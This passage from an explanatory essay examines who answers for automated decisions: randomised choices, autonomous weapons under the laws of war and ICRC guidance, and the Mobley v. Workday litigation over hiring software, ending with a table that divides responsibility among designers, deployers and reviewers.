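That matters if people want to hold the robot itself accountable. It does not excuse the company, which still had its reasons for using the lottery. Someone decided to use one, which options to include, and what odds to give each. Similarly, an officer who rolled a die to choose which village to shell would be no less guilty than one who picked the village himself. Sparrow observes that randomness alone does not make a machine autonomous, so responsibility stays with the person who chose to use it.

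Whoever installed the lottery can answer for it quite fully. They should be able to show that every option in the draw was eligible, that they had the right to settle the choice this way, and that the draw was fair. Fairness is easy to check. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and an auditor who has the seed can repeat the draw. To show that it didn't try seeds until the person it prefers won, a company could announce in advance that the seed will be the next day's national lottery numbers.

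They can explain why Connie lost rather than Alex only by pointing to the draw. There was no better explanation if the choice was hard, but if it was easy, the lottery was the wrong method and the person who installed it is to blame.

### Responsibility in war

The laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful. In its position paper, the ICRC holds that this duty falls on those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill surrendering soldiers is as guilty as one who uses a rifle.

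Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended an unlawful strike. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge. Under command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* points out that this is hard to establish against a commander who could not have foreseen or prevented an atrocity. The doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it is not a person. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander was at fault for using the weapon at all.

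*State responsibility* does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This could close the compensation gap and part of the accountability gap. But victims usually depend on their own government to press the claim, and that government may have lost the war or have no interest in them.

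The ICRC would also prevent some responsibility gaps by ruling out certain weapons. It says that if machine learning changes how a weapon works after it is activated, and users cannot predict the effects, the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature and so already unlawful. Matthias thought it unrealistic to forgo learning machines in general, but this looks much more realistic for a missile than for a lift.

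These rules don't cover the choice between the bridge and the road. If both attacks were lawful, no one has committed a crime and the state owes no compensation for a violation. Superiors, an inquiry or parliament can still hold the commander to account for choosing the attack that killed three people, but this depends on whether the army kept a record of the choice. It may not have kept one if the weapon made the choice.

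### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering who answers when software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform run by the software company Workday and that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

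In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the laws against discrimination did not cover a software vendor. These laws define an employer to include its agents, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's software do part of their traditional job by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. It made no difference that software did this instead of a person. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

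Lin supported this with a hypothetical responsibility gap. If a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, employers who used it unknowingly would not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they did not intend to discriminate. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent means it can be held liable. Employers still cannot escape liability by handing hiring to somebody else.

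She dismissed the claim that Workday itself discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had not alleged facts showing intent. The claims of *disparate impact*, which concern neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, went ahead. They do not require proof of intent, and an employer can generally defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it. The law can therefore require a justification for a program's weights even if nobody chose them with bad motives or could have predicted what the program would learn. This avoids the control condition that creates Matthias's gap.

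In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 22 June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under Californian law from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, she also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans on procedural grounds. In July, Workday failed to get permission to appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination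 law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. The applicants argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether the tools discriminate (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's reply, filed on 10 November, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each employer switches on and configures the features, and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It also says that 112 employers had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from both groups.

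That comparison could weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, though a fair test would compare rejection rates among similar applicants. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Whether applicants can sue as a group matters for accountability as well as procedure. If they must sue alone, each must first show that the software scored them, and applicants often don't know whether an employer used it. A bias that appears only across thousands of decisions would also be very hard to prove from one. Even if the plaintiffs won on every point, their victory would not give Connie a legal claim to an explanation if no protected trait was involved, though the company could still owe her one.

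### Dividing the responsibility

The people who set a machine's weights, those who deploy it and those who review its choices can each answer for something different. The table lists who they could be.

| | In war | In hiring | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of weights | The commanders who set the limit on civilian harm, and their state | The employer, and the supplier if it set or trained the weights | Why they chose this trade-off, and who had a say in it |
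| Decision to deploy | The officer who activated the weapon, those who approved it for use, and their state | The employer that switched the software on, and the supplier for what it said about the product | What the tests showed, and which cases the system cannot handle |
| Single case | The person who approved the strike, if they had time, information and authority; otherwise those who deployed the weapon | The recruiter, on the same condition; otherwise the employer | Why they chose this option, or why neither was better and how they picked |
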